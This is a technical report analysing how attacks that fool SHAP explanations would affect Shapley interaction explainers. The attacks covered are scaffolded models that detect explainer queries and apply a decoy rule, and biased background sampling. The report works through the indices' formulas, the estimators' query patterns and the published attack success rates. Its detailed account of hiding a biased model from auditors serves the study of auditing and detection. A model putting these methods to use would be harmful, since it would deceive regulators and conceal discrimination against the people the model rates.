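# Attacks that fool SHAP, applied to Shapley interaction explainers

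## Shapley values, interaction indices and the two attacks

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a positive or negative score for how far that feature moved the output from the average output. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017. Auditors can use it to check whether a model that rates defendants or loan applicants relies on race or sex. Shapley interaction indices extend the idea to groups of features, most often pairs, and measure how far a group's joint effect differs from the separate effects of its members.

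Researchers have found two ways to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from SHAP. A developer can build a model that behaves well only on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates, or can leave the model unchanged and pick the reference data so that the feature looks unimportant. The published demonstrations target scores for single features. Whether the same tricks work on scores for pairs of features depends on what those scores measure and which inputs they are computed from.

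### The audit

Auditors in this literature have black-box access, meaning they can submit any input to the model and read the output but cannot inspect its code or parameters. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a developer who wants to deploy a biased classifier for parole, bail or credit decisions and must first give regulators and customers this access. (LIME is a related explainer that fits a simple linear model to the outputs on randomly altered copies of an input.) Regulators will probably refuse approval if they find the bias, so the developer has a reason to fool whatever explainer they use.

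*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes how such an audit might run. The auditor first asks for the model's outputs on everyone in the company's dataset, split by the sensitive feature, and finds that one group does worse on average. The company replies that the gap comes from other features that correlate with the sensitive one. In the paper's toy case, the job involves carrying heavy objects, and the hiring decisions depend on height and muscle mass, both of which differ by sex. A model that ignores sex could then still produce a gap in hiring rates. The auditor needs to know how much of the gap comes from the sex feature itself, and so turns to Shapley values.

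Computing Shapley values and interaction indices requires the company's permission to query its model at arbitrary points, and a set of real data rows. The company provides only a small sample of rows for privacy reasons. It therefore controls both the model and the rows, and one attack tampers with the model while the other tampers with the rows.

### Coalitions, hybrid inputs and the value function

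A model trained on ten features cannot run on six, so to find its output without the other four, SHAP replaces their values with values from other people's records.

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $x$ the input to be explained. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep their values from $x$. The remaining features take their values from one of the $M$ rows of reference data that make up the background sample, and the result is called a hybrid input. Suppose the explained applicant is 24 years old and employed, and a background row describes a retired 67-year-old. If the coalition contains age but not employment status, the hybrid input is a retired 24-year-old. The model's training data probably contained no such applicant, but the model still returns an output.

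The value function $v(S)$ is the model's average output over the hybrid inputs for coalition $S$:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f\big(x_S,\; z^{(m)}_{N\setminus S}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the set of values taken from the explained input, and $z^{(m)}_{N\setminus S}$ is the set taken from background row $m$. For the full coalition, $v(N)$ is $f(x)$, the output on the explained input, and for the empty coalition, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average output on the unmodified background rows. For every other coalition, the model runs on inputs that combine some values from $x$ with the remaining values from a background row.

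Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, call this the interventional value function. Their alternative, the observational value function, averages the output over data that agree with $x$ on the coalition's features, so few of the inputs are unrealistic, such as a retired 24-year-old. KernelSHAP, the popular general-purpose SHAP algorithm, approximates the interventional version. Laberge and colleagues attack only that version, which they list as a limitation of their method. The number of background rows is often small. Laberge and colleagues note that common explainers in the SHAP library draw 100 rows at random from any larger reference dataset.

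The Shapley value of feature $i$, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ joins the coalition, taken over all $n!$ orders in which the features can be added one at a time, starting from the empty coalition. The fraction in the formula is the share of these orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

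In each order the changes add up to the whole distance from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$, so the averages do too:

$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

Game theorists call this property efficiency. The Shapley value is the only scheme that has it together with linearity (the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores), symmetry (interchangeable features get equal scores) and the dummy property (a feature that never changes $v$ scores zero). The audit depends on efficiency. Laberge and colleagues show that if the explained inputs come from one group and the background rows from the other, the averaged Shapley values sum to the gap between the two groups' average outputs. The auditor can then see how much of that gap is attributed to the sensitive feature.

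### What a pair score adds

Take a model with two yes/no features, a and b, that approves an applicant only if both are yes. The explained applicant has both features and the single background row has neither. Then $v(\emptyset)$, $v(\{a\})$ and $v(\{b\})$ are all 0, and $v(\{a,b\})$ is 1. Adding the second feature raises the value from 0 to 1, and each feature comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

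If the rule is instead a points system in which a and b each contribute half a point, the Shapley values are again ½ and ½. Under the rule "approve if either a or b", whichever feature joins first earns the point, and the values are still ½ and ½, so all three rules have the same explanation.

The discrete derivative of the pair tells them apart:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

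The interaction between two features is the effect of adding both to $S$, minus the effects of adding each one alone. When there are only two features, $S$ must be empty. The "both" rule gives $1-0-0+0=1$, the points system gives $1-½-½+0=0$, and the "either" rule gives $1-1-1+0=-1$. A positive value means the features work in combination, and a negative value means either can substitute for the other. If $a$ is a high income and $b$ is being male, a score of 1 means the high income led to approval only because the applicant was a man.

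shapiq's *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, the introduction to a Python package for such scores, has a more natural case. A model predicts a price of $454,000 for a house near San Francisco, and the Shapley values credit both its longitude and its latitude. Once pairs get scores of their own, latitude's individual contribution vanishes and reappears as an interaction with longitude, because the two coordinates pin down the city only when taken together.

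The general reason, according to Bordt and von Luxburg, is that a Shapley value divides every joint effect evenly among the features involved and adds the shares to each feature's own effect. Nobody can recover the parts from the sum, and a feature with interactions of opposite sign can score zero.

### Four indices

With more than two features, $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ usually changes with $S$. For example, income and sex may interact strongly for applicants with no credit history and hardly at all for the rest. An interaction index averages these values over the possible coalitions. Its order is the size of the largest group of features it scores, so an order-2 index scores single features and pairs. Proposed indices differ in how they weight the coalitions and in whether the scores must add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

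**The Shapley interaction index (SII)**, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999, scores a pair by

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

and leaves each single feature with its ordinary Shapley value. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the weights in terms of random orders: glue $i$ and $j$ into one artificial feature, shuffle, and evaluate the discrete derivative at whatever comes before it. SII scores do not add up. The Shapley values already use up the whole of $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, and the pair scores come on top. Under the "both" rule they total ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, although the output rose by only 1.

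**k-SII** repairs this by taking the pair scores out of the single ones. At order 2 it keeps $I_{ij}$ for each pair and sets

$$\Phi_i=\phi_i-\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}I_{ij}$$

for each single feature. Each pair thus costs its two members half its score apiece, and the total comes out right. The "both" rule gets 0, 0 and 1, which is how most people would describe it. Bordt and von Luxburg introduced the general version under the name n-Shapley Values, with coefficients from the Bernoulli numbers at higher orders. The name k-SII, where k is the order, is the one that Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, use.

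**Shapley-Taylor**, the proposal of Dhamdhere and colleagues, also adds up, but gets there differently. A single feature receives only what it contributes on its own, $v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)$. The pairs absorb all the rest:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

The random-order formulation shuffles all the features separately and evaluates the discrete derivative at the set of features that precede both $i$ and $j$. The index is named by analogy with the Taylor series, where the low-order terms are derivatives at a starting point and a remainder term accounts for the rest.

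**Faith-Shap** starts from regression. Shapley values are the coefficients of the best additive approximation to $v$, under a certain weighting of the coalitions and with an exact fit at $\emptyset$ and $N$. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, add a term for every pair and solve the same kind of problem. At order 2 the scores $E$ minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}E_i-\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}E_{ij}\Big)^2$$

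subject to an exact fit at $N$, which guarantees that they add up. For pairs the solution is again a weighted average of discrete derivatives:

$$E_{ij}=6\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{(|S|+1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

The single scores need the Möbius transform, $a(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}v(L)$, which isolates the part of $v$ that appears only when all the members of $T$ are present. At order 2 the general formula of Tsai and colleagues simplifies to

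$$E_i=v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\ge 3}\frac{2\,(|T|-2)}{|T|\,(|T|+1)}\,a(T)$$

A rule with four conditions separates all four indices. Suppose the model approves only if a, b, c and d all hold, the explained applicant meets every condition, and the background row meets none. The formulas then give these scores (a calculation):

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all ten scores |
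|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

Negative single-feature scores appear even though no condition counts against the applicant, because an order-2 explanation has no term for a four-way effect. k-SII and Faith-Shap assign that effect to the pairs, whose scores then add up to too much, and the negative single-feature scores cancel the excess.

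Bordt and von Luxburg prove that when a model has no effects of three or more features, k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree under the interventional value function and recover the model's components exactly. *TT-FSI* (2026), which gives a faster way to compute Faith-Shap, restates that the index's scores reproduce $v$ at every coalition if $v$ has no interactions above the chosen order.

When higher-order effects do exist, the choice of index can change the sign of a pair's score. Tsai and colleagues consider a team of eleven in which any group of two or more earns one unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, while a lone worker earns nothing. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the built-in penalty of −0.1. SII gives zero, and Shapley-Taylor gives a positive score, as though the two workers helped each other. Tsai and colleagues use this example to argue for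 their own index, Faith-Shap. Dhamdhere and colleagues hold that SII's lack of efficiency makes it exaggerate interactions or get their sign wrong. Fumagalli and colleagues object that Faith-Shap's scores shift whenever the maximum order changes, and prove that pairwise SII solves a least-squares problem of its own. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), whose package computes all four indices, reserves the term "Shapley interactions" for indices that satisfy efficiency, which excludes plain SII. For an audit, it is sensible to fix the index before anyone sees a score, because otherwise a developer could pick the index that gives the sign they want.

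The weights also matter for the attacks. SII gives coalitions of every size the same total weight, Shapley-Taylor favours small coalitions, and Faith-Shap favours medium-sized ones. With ten features, eight remain outside the pair. Calculated from the formulas, the coalition containing none of those eight carries 11 per cent of the weight in SII, 20 per cent in Shapley-Taylor and 5 per cent in Faith-Shap. The coalition containing all eight carries 11, 2 and 5 per cent respectively. Only the term for this largest coalition includes $v(N)$, the model's output on the real applicant.

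### The two attacks

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, distinguishes attacks that substitute an adversarial model from attacks that change the data used to produce an explanation. The two attacks discussed here include one of each kind.

The adversarial model comes from Slack and colleagues, who call it a scaffold. It contains a biased rule, a harmless-looking decoy rule, and a classifier that predicts whether an input is realistic. Real applicants look realistic, so the scaffold applies the biased rule to them. The explainer mostly submits hybrid inputs, such as the retired 24-year-old, and the scaffold applies the decoy rule to these. For most coalitions, $v(S)$ therefore reflects the decoy rule, and so does a score built from differences in $v$. The attack depends on hybrid inputs being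 easy to recognise, which they often are because mixing two records breaks the correlations between features. It doesn't hide the decisions themselves, so anyone who compares the outputs for real members of the two groups will still see the disparity.

Biased background sampling, the attack of Laberge and colleagues, does not change the model. A Shapley value computed with $M$ background rows is the average of $M$ values, each computed with one row. The company can therefore work out in advance which rows make the sensitive feature look important and give the auditor a sample that contains few of them. The auditor already has the model's outputs for the whole dataset and would notice a crude selection by comparing them with the outputs on the sample. The method therefore balances lowering the sensitive feature's score against keeping the distribution of the model's outputs on the chosen rows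 close to that over the full data. Every row in the sample is genuine, and an auditor who reruns SHAP on it will reproduce the company's figures.

### Two senses of "detection"

The two papers use the word "detection" for opposite things. In Slack and colleagues' paper, a classifier inside the scaffold, usually called an out-of-distribution detector, picks out inputs that do not come from the real data, and its success helps the developer. In Laberge and colleagues' paper, the auditor runs statistical tests on whether the company drew its sample at random, and success means that the company gets caught. Here and below, "attack detection" means only the auditor's finding that someone has manipulated an explanation.

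A scaffold involves two kinds of detection. Its out-of-distribution detector has to identify the explainer's queries, and an auditor may try to detect the scaffold from its outputs. Biased background sampling involves only attack detection, because the model processes every input as it did before.

### Direct tests

Searches of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no experiment that runs either attack against an interaction explainer. Some work comes close. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) reuses the scaffold, but in a study of abductive explanations, which are sets of feature values that suffice to fix a prediction. *SHLIME* (2025) offers a defence against the scaffold for SHAP and LIME. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) combines Shapley interactions with adversarial attacks, but its attacks are small changes to an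 input that make a neural network misclassify it. It uses the interaction scores to explain why those changes work and does not try to falsify the scores.

The measured results for the two attacks therefore cover only single-feature scores. This report uses the formulas above to calculate how a scaffold alters a pair score, how far a biased background can shrink one, and how much an interaction explainer's extra queries would help an auditor catch a scaffold.

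## Which inputs an interaction explainer queries, and how many

For ten features, SHAP returns ten scores, while an order-2 explanation contains 55, ten for single features and 45 for pairs. If the auditor computes the scores exactly, the pair scores require no model queries beyond those for exact Shapley values. Estimating the pair scores does require more queries, and each extra query is another input that a scaffold may misclassify.

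### Exact computation

The Shapley value and the interaction indices, including those for groups of three or more features, are all weighted sums of the same $2^n$ values $v(S)$, one for each coalition $S$. Only the weights differ. With ten features, there are 1,024 values. Fumagalli and colleagues state that exact Shapley values and exact SII scores both require $2^n$ evaluations.

An auditor who has computed exact Shapley values and kept the table can therefore calculate pair scores later without running the model again. A developer cannot tell from the queries which scores the auditor wants, and so cannot build a scaffold that applies one decoy rule for Shapley values and another for pair scores.

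Filling the table takes many model runs. Each $v(S)$ takes $M$ runs, one per background row, except $v(N)$, which takes one. The calculated counts below assume 100 background rows. The last two columns give the number of unknowns, including a constant, in a regression that estimates the scores.

| Features | Coalitions | Model runs | Unknowns, single features only | Unknowns, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
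| 10 | 1,024 | 102,301 | 11 | 56 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 6.6 million | 17 | 137 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105 million | 21 | 211 |

For their benchmark problems with up to 16 features or other components, Muschalik and colleagues computed and saved the value of every subset, so other researchers don't have to repeat up to 65,536 evaluations in each experiment. With twenty features, an auditor has to estimate, because a company is unlikely to let the auditor run its model 105 million times to explain one decision.

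### Why estimated pair scores cost more

The effect of adding one feature to a coalition is the difference between two entries in the table. A pair's discrete derivative combines four.

The gap is wider in permutation sampling, an older method that shuffles the features, adds them one at a time and records how the value changes. With ten features, one shuffle requires 11 coalition values and updates all ten Shapley estimates. Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *SVARM-IQ* that, for SII, a shuffle updates only pairs of adjacent features. Nine of the 45 pairs are adjacent in each shuffle, and their discrete derivatives require 20 coalition values. Updating each pair once on average therefore takes five shuffles and 100 values, about nine times as many values as updating each feature once (own calculation).

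Regression reuses coalitions better, but it has more to estimate. With ten features, a regression for Shapley values has 11 unknowns, so it needs at least 11 different coalitions for a unique solution. A regression that includes pairs, such as the one for Faith-Shap, has 56 unknowns and needs at least 56. An accurate solution usually takes more coalitions in both cases.

### How three estimators reuse coalitions

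Newer methods get more out of each model run by using every sampled coalition to update every pair. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues introduced the first of them in *SHAP-IQ* (2023). They rewrote each interaction score as a weighted sum over all coalitions:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N}\gamma\big(|T|,\,|T\cap\{i,j\}|\big)\,\big[v(T)-v(\emptyset)\big]$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ depends only on the size of the coalition and on how many members of the pair it contains. It is positive if the coalition contains both or neither and negative if it contains exactly one. With ten features, a coalition of five contains both members of 10 pairs, neither member of 10, and one member of 25. Its SII coefficient works out to +1/504 for each pair with both or neither member in the coalition and −1/630 for each pair with one, so a single value of $v$ contributes to all 45 scores.

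SHAP-IQ first evaluates every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes. It does this for each size where the expected number of draws is at least the number of coalitions. With ten features, for instance, there are only ten coalitions of size 1, and random draws would soon repeat them. It then samples coalitions from the remaining sizes, divides each weighted value by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages the results, which gives unbiased estimates. Subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ doesn't change the full sum, but it helps in a sample, where the coefficients no longer cancel and a large $v(\emptyset)$ would add noise.

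KernelSHAP-IQ uses the same border rule but replaces the weighted average with a series of regressions. It samples its coalitions once and evaluates the model on them once. The first regression estimates the Shapley values, just as KernelSHAP does, and uses them to predict $v(S)$ for each sampled coalition. These predictions go wrong where a coalition splits a pair. Under the "both" rule, for example, the prediction for a coalition with only one of the two features includes half of an effect that should be absent. A second regression fits the remaining errors as

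$$v(S)-\hat v_1(S)\approx-\frac12\sum_{|\{i,j\}\cap S|=1}I_{ij}$$

where $\hat v_1(S)$ is the prediction from the Shapley values, and the sum runs over the pairs that have exactly one member in $S$. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for pairs this procedure converges to the exact SII scores. For larger groups they rely on a conjecture that they checked numerically, and they warn that poor estimates at one order degrade the next. They also tested a shortcut that fits all orders in a single regression. It does well with few evaluations but does not converge to the right pair scores.

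SVARM-IQ groups coalitions into strata. For a given pair, it assigns each coalition to a stratum based on which of the two features are present and how many other features are present. With ten features, each pair has 4 × 9 = 36 strata. Every coalition belongs to exactly one stratum per pair, so a single evaluation updates one average for each of the 45 pairs. The method uses the chosen index's weights only at the end, to combine these averages, so the same sample can yield pair scores for SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. Stratifying helps if coalitions of similar size and composition have similar values, because the averages then converge quickly.

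### Published accuracy

All three papers plot error against the number of coalition evaluations, mostly on models small enough for the researchers to calculate exact scores too. The clearest result for a stated number of evaluations comes from Kolpaczki and colleagues, who divided a photograph into 16 patches and explained an image classifier's output. Exact scores took 65,536 evaluations. With 5,000 (7.6 per cent as many), SVARM-IQ's scores for single patches and pairs looked almost identical to the exact ones. Permutation sampling with the same number of evaluations produced pair scores with badly wrong magnitudes and signs. This was one run on one image, judged by eye, but it suggests that an auditor using a poor estimator could report a pair as redundant when its members reinforce each other.

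Kolpaczki and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the mean squared error that is inversely proportional to the number of sampled evaluations, so halving the guaranteed root-mean-square error takes four times as many evaluations. For twenty features and a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, 13,600 evaluations in the main sampling stage guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05 for a pair's SII, even if every stratum has the largest possible variance. Real models usually vary less within a stratum and need fewer evaluations.

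No estimator performed best in every experiment. Fumagalli and colleagues found that KernelSHAP-IQ clearly beat the sampling methods on models of bike rentals (12 features) and California house prices (8 features). For pairs of words in a film-review classifier, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ did about equally well. The experiments in *SHAP-IQ* used up to 16,384 evaluations, the number needed for exact computation on the 14-word reviews. On those reviews, SHAP-IQ beat permutation sampling for SII and Shapley-Taylor but lost to regression for Faith-Shap. On an artificial 30-feature problem, it also beat regression.

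An audit would need more model runs than these budgets suggest. The word experiments deleted the absent words and the house-price experiment replaced absent features with their means, so each coalition took only one model run. Averaging over 100 background rows would turn 5,000 coalition evaluations into about 500,000 runs. Problems with few features need fewer evaluations. The example code that Muschalik and colleagues supply with their package sets a budget of 1,024, enough to cover every coalition of ten features.

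SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, handle inputs with hundreds of features, such as long texts, by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

### Tree models

Decision trees can be explained without sampling. A tree sends each input through yes/no tests on single features until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Software that can read the tests and leaves can calculate the effect of leaving out a feature without substituting a value for it. The software follows the explained input's branch at each test on a coalition feature. When a test uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training rows that took that branch.

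In this form, a tree explainer submits no hybrid inputs, so a scaffold's out-of-distribution detector has nothing to detect. Another form uses background rows, but it also reads the tree directly. TreeSHAP-IQ extends the tree approach from Shapley values to interactions, and Muschalik and colleagues include it in their package for models built with the common machine-learning libraries scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM.

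An auditor with only black-box access cannot use these methods, because they need the tests, the leaf values and, for the version without background rows, the training counts. If a company hands over a file with all of this, the scores apply to the model in that file, and the auditor must still check that the same model makes the real decisions. The averaging rule also differs from the interventional value function, so the two can give different scores for the same model.

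### Which coalitions carry the weight

The scaffold's detector is least accurate on inputs that look like real records. Coalitions of size 0 and $n$ produce only real records. A coalition of size 1 changes one value in a background row, and a coalition of size $n-1$ changes one value in the applicant's record. One change can create an implausible record, such as the retired 24-year-old, but coalitions of sizes in between mix the two records more thoroughly.

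The coefficients in SHAP-IQ's weighted sum show how much these near-real inputs matter. For a Shapley value, ignoring signs, the coefficients of all coalitions containing feature $i$ at any one size add up to $1/n$, and so do those of all coalitions without it. Sizes 1 to $n-1$ have both kinds of coalition. Size 0 has only the kind without $i$, and size $n$ only the kind with it. The total is 2, and the sizes 0, 1, $n-1$ and $n$ together account for

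$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac1n+\frac2n+\frac2n+\frac1n\right)=\frac3n$$

For the SII of a pair, the coefficients at each size add up to $1/(n-1)$ for coalitions with neither feature, $2/(n-1)$ for those with one, and $1/(n-1)$ for those with both, wherever such coalitions exist. The total is 4, and the same four sizes account for

$$\frac14\left(\frac{1}{n-1}+\frac{3}{n-1}+\frac{3}{n-1}+\frac{1}{n-1}\right)=\frac{2}{n-1}$$

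With ten features the shares are 30 per cent for a Shapley value and 22 per cent for a pair's SII. With twenty they fall to 15 and 10.5 per cent. The other indices distribute the weight differently (calculated for ten features):

| Coalition size | Shapley value | SII or k-SII pair | Shapley-Taylor pair | Faith-Shap pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 8.3% | 14.4% | 5.2% |
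| 2 to 8 | 70.0% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| 9 | 10.0% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Pair scores therefore depend somewhat more than Shapley values on thoroughly mixed inputs, and Faith-Shap depends on them most. A hybrid input can be turned back into a real record by changing at most $\min(|S|,n-|S|)$ values. The weighted average of this bound is 2.5 for a Shapley value, 2.7 for an SII or Shapley-Taylor pair and 3.1 for a Faith-Shap pair. The totals of 2 and 4 also matter when the coalition values are noisy, for instance because the background sample is small. If every value is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, a Shapley value can be wrong by up to $2\varepsilon$ and a pair's SII by up to $4\varepsilon$.

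The sum of all the pair scores behaves differently from any single one. In the five-feature example above, the 20 positive coefficients and the 25 negative ones cancel exactly. *SHAP-IQ* proves that this happens for SII at every size from 2 to $n-2$. Adding up the coefficients that remain gives (a calculation)

$$\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq N} I_{ij}=\frac n2\big[v(\emptyset)+v(N)\big]-\frac12\sum_{i\in N}\big[v(\{i\})+v(N\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

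The thoroughly mixed inputs determine how the total is divided among the pairs but don't affect the total. With ten features, an auditor can calculate the total from just 22 coalitions, where each input differs from a real record in at most one value.

### How artificial the queries look

A coalition's weight in a score is separate from how often the explainer queries it. Exact computation evaluates every coalition once, whichever index is used. With ten features, the 22 coalitions closest to real records therefore receive only 2 per cent of the queries, but they carry 30 per cent of the weight in a Shapley value and 22 per cent in a pair's SII.

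By default, KernelSHAP-IQ draws a coalition of size $t$ from $n$ features with probability proportional to $1/(t(n-t))$, which favours small and large coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues took this rule from KernelSHAP and used similar weights for SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ in their tests. A Shapley explainer and an interaction explainer that use this sampler with the same budget therefore submit the same mix of inputs. SVARM-IQ's default makes every coalition size equally likely, so it queries more medium-sized coalitions.

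Near-real coalitions make up a smaller share of the queries when the auditor raises the budget to get usable pair scores. With ten features, the default rule already includes all 22 near-real coalitions at a budget of 100, where they are 22 per cent of the evaluations. By calculation, their share falls to 11 per cent at 200 and 4.4 per cent at 500. A regression for Shapley values needs only 11 coalitions, so it could in principle use near-real ones alone. A regression that includes pairs needs 56, so at least 34 must come from sizes 2 to 8. Most of the extra queries that pair scores require are therefore thorough mixtures of two people's records, which should be the easiest for an out-of-distribution detector to recognise.

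## Scaffolded models and interaction scores

Pair scores depend on the same hybrid inputs as Shapley values, so a scaffold's decoy rule should determine most of each pair score too. Only the model's output on the real applicant still follows the biased rule. An ideal scaffold spreads the difference between the two rules' outputs on that applicant equally over all features and all pairs.

### The original experiments

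Slack and colleagues gave their scaffolds biased rules. For COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the rule predicted 1 for every African-American defendant and 0 for everyone else. For Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 US communities, the rule depended only on the white share of the population. For German Credit, which covers about 1,000 loan applicants, it depended only on gender.

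The decoy rule needed an input unrelated to race or gender. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, Slack and colleagues added synthetic features uncorrelated with race. One version of the decoy rule copied a single synthetic feature. Another took the exclusive-or (XOR) of two, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For German Credit, the decoy rule used an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

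The out-of-distribution detector was a random forest, which classifies an input by the votes of its decision trees, here 100. Slack and colleagues built each scaffold on 90 per cent of the records and ran KernelSHAP on the rest. They counted how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked first among the attributions. They also compared the scaffold's predictions on real records with those of the biased rule.

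| Dataset | Sensitive feature loses first place, one decoy feature | Same, XOR of two decoy features | Agreement with the biased rule on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| German Credit | 85% | not tested | 80% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 71% | 75% |

The disagreement rates in the last column qualify the results in the first. A decoy rule that works like a coin toss agrees with the biased rule half the time by chance. On Communities and Crime, where the result was perfect, the scaffold disagreed with the biased rule on 25 per cent of real communities. By calculation, it must have applied the decoy rule to about 50 per cent of them, and so used the biased rule on only about half. The same calculation for COMPAS puts about 18 per cent of defendants under the decoy rule.

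*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes the attack as a trade-off between reproducing the biased rule on real inputs and producing the decoy's explanations. A developer can shift the balance by changing how certain the detector must be that an input is real before the scaffold applies the biased rule. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) varied this threshold on COMPAS. With a stricter threshold, the scaffold applied the biased rule to fewer defendants, and explainers ranked race first less often.

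Slack and colleagues also trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS. They measured quality by the F1 score, which penalises both missed hybrids and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. SHAP began to miss race at an F1 of about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. LIME held up against weaker detectors but failed almost entirely above 0.8. *SHLIME* reports nearly identical curves, with SHAP's decline starting at about 0.5. Its experiments reused most of the original code, so they are more a check of the computation than a new test of the method.

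Success rates vary more when other researchers build the scaffolds. In Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's experiments with one decoy feature, SHAP still ranked the sensitive feature first in 43 per cent of COMPAS cases, 10 per cent of German Credit cases and 18 per cent of Communities and Crime cases. The corresponding figures from Slack and colleagues are 16, 15 and 0 per cent. Both teams found that the attack usually works, but neither set of percentages reliably predicts how often it will work on a new model.

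### Why the attack should transfer

Slack and colleagues trained a detector against SHAP by taking a real record, choosing a random subset of its features and replacing their values with background values. An explainer builds a hybrid input for a coalition in the same way. The training procedure does not use Shapley values or the weights that turn coalition values into scores. The detector's training data already includes the kinds of inputs that KernelSHAP-IQ or SVARM-IQ would submit.

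The tabular explainer in the package by Muschalik and colleagues can fill in absent features from background data without regard to the features that remain, as KernelSHAP does. This option is available for both Shapley values and interaction indices. A second option takes the remaining features into account, but the prediction that attacks will transfer applies to the first.

Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the developer does not know which explainer the auditor uses or when the audit takes place, so the scaffold can rely only on the submitted inputs.

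A scaffold can fail when an explainer builds its inputs differently from the one the scaffold was trained against. LIME adds random noise to every feature, whereas KernelSHAP combines two records into a hybrid. Slack and colleagues found that scaffolds trained against LIME failed against SHAP, while those trained against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A scaffold trained on KernelSHAP's hybrids could therefore fail to fool an interaction explainer that builds its inputs differently.

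Results for another Shapley estimator, IME, suggest a further limit. IME estimates each feature's Shapley value separately, by sampling random orders and background records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained detectors specifically against it, using one decoy feature, and compared how often the sensitive feature still came first:

| Dataset | SHAP | IME |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 43% | 77% |
| German Credit | 10% | 67% |
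| Communities and Crime | 18% | 7.5% |

Two methods that estimate the same kind of score can thus differ greatly in how easily a scaffold fools them. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that IME may be more robust because it fits no linear model. Another reason could be that IME took its replacement values from actual training records, while SHAP's background in these experiments consisted of cluster centres, each an average over many records. A mixture of two real records may be harder for the scaffold to recognise than a mixture of a real record and an average.

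If the background explains the difference, the published SHAP results overstate the threat to an interaction explainer that uses real rows. Slack and colleagues varied the background and found that a scaffold trained for ten cluster centres worked equally well against five or fifteen, and better against all zeros. But all of those rows are artificial, and nobody has separated the effect of the background from the effect of the estimator.

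### The uniform offset

The effect of an ideal scaffold on any score can be calculated exactly. Let $f$ now denote the biased rule alone, $h$ the decoy rule, and $v_h$ the value function of the decoy rule on its own. Suppose the detector recognises every hybrid input and also classifies the unmodified background rows as artificial, which is plausible if they are cluster centres. The scaffold's value function then differs from the decoy's at one coalition only:

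$$v(N)=v_h(N)+d,\qquad d=f(x)-h(x)$$

When the features are added in a random order, the value follows the decoy rule until the last feature joins, which changes it by an extra $d$. Each feature comes last in $1/n$ of the orders, so each Shapley value gains $d/n$.

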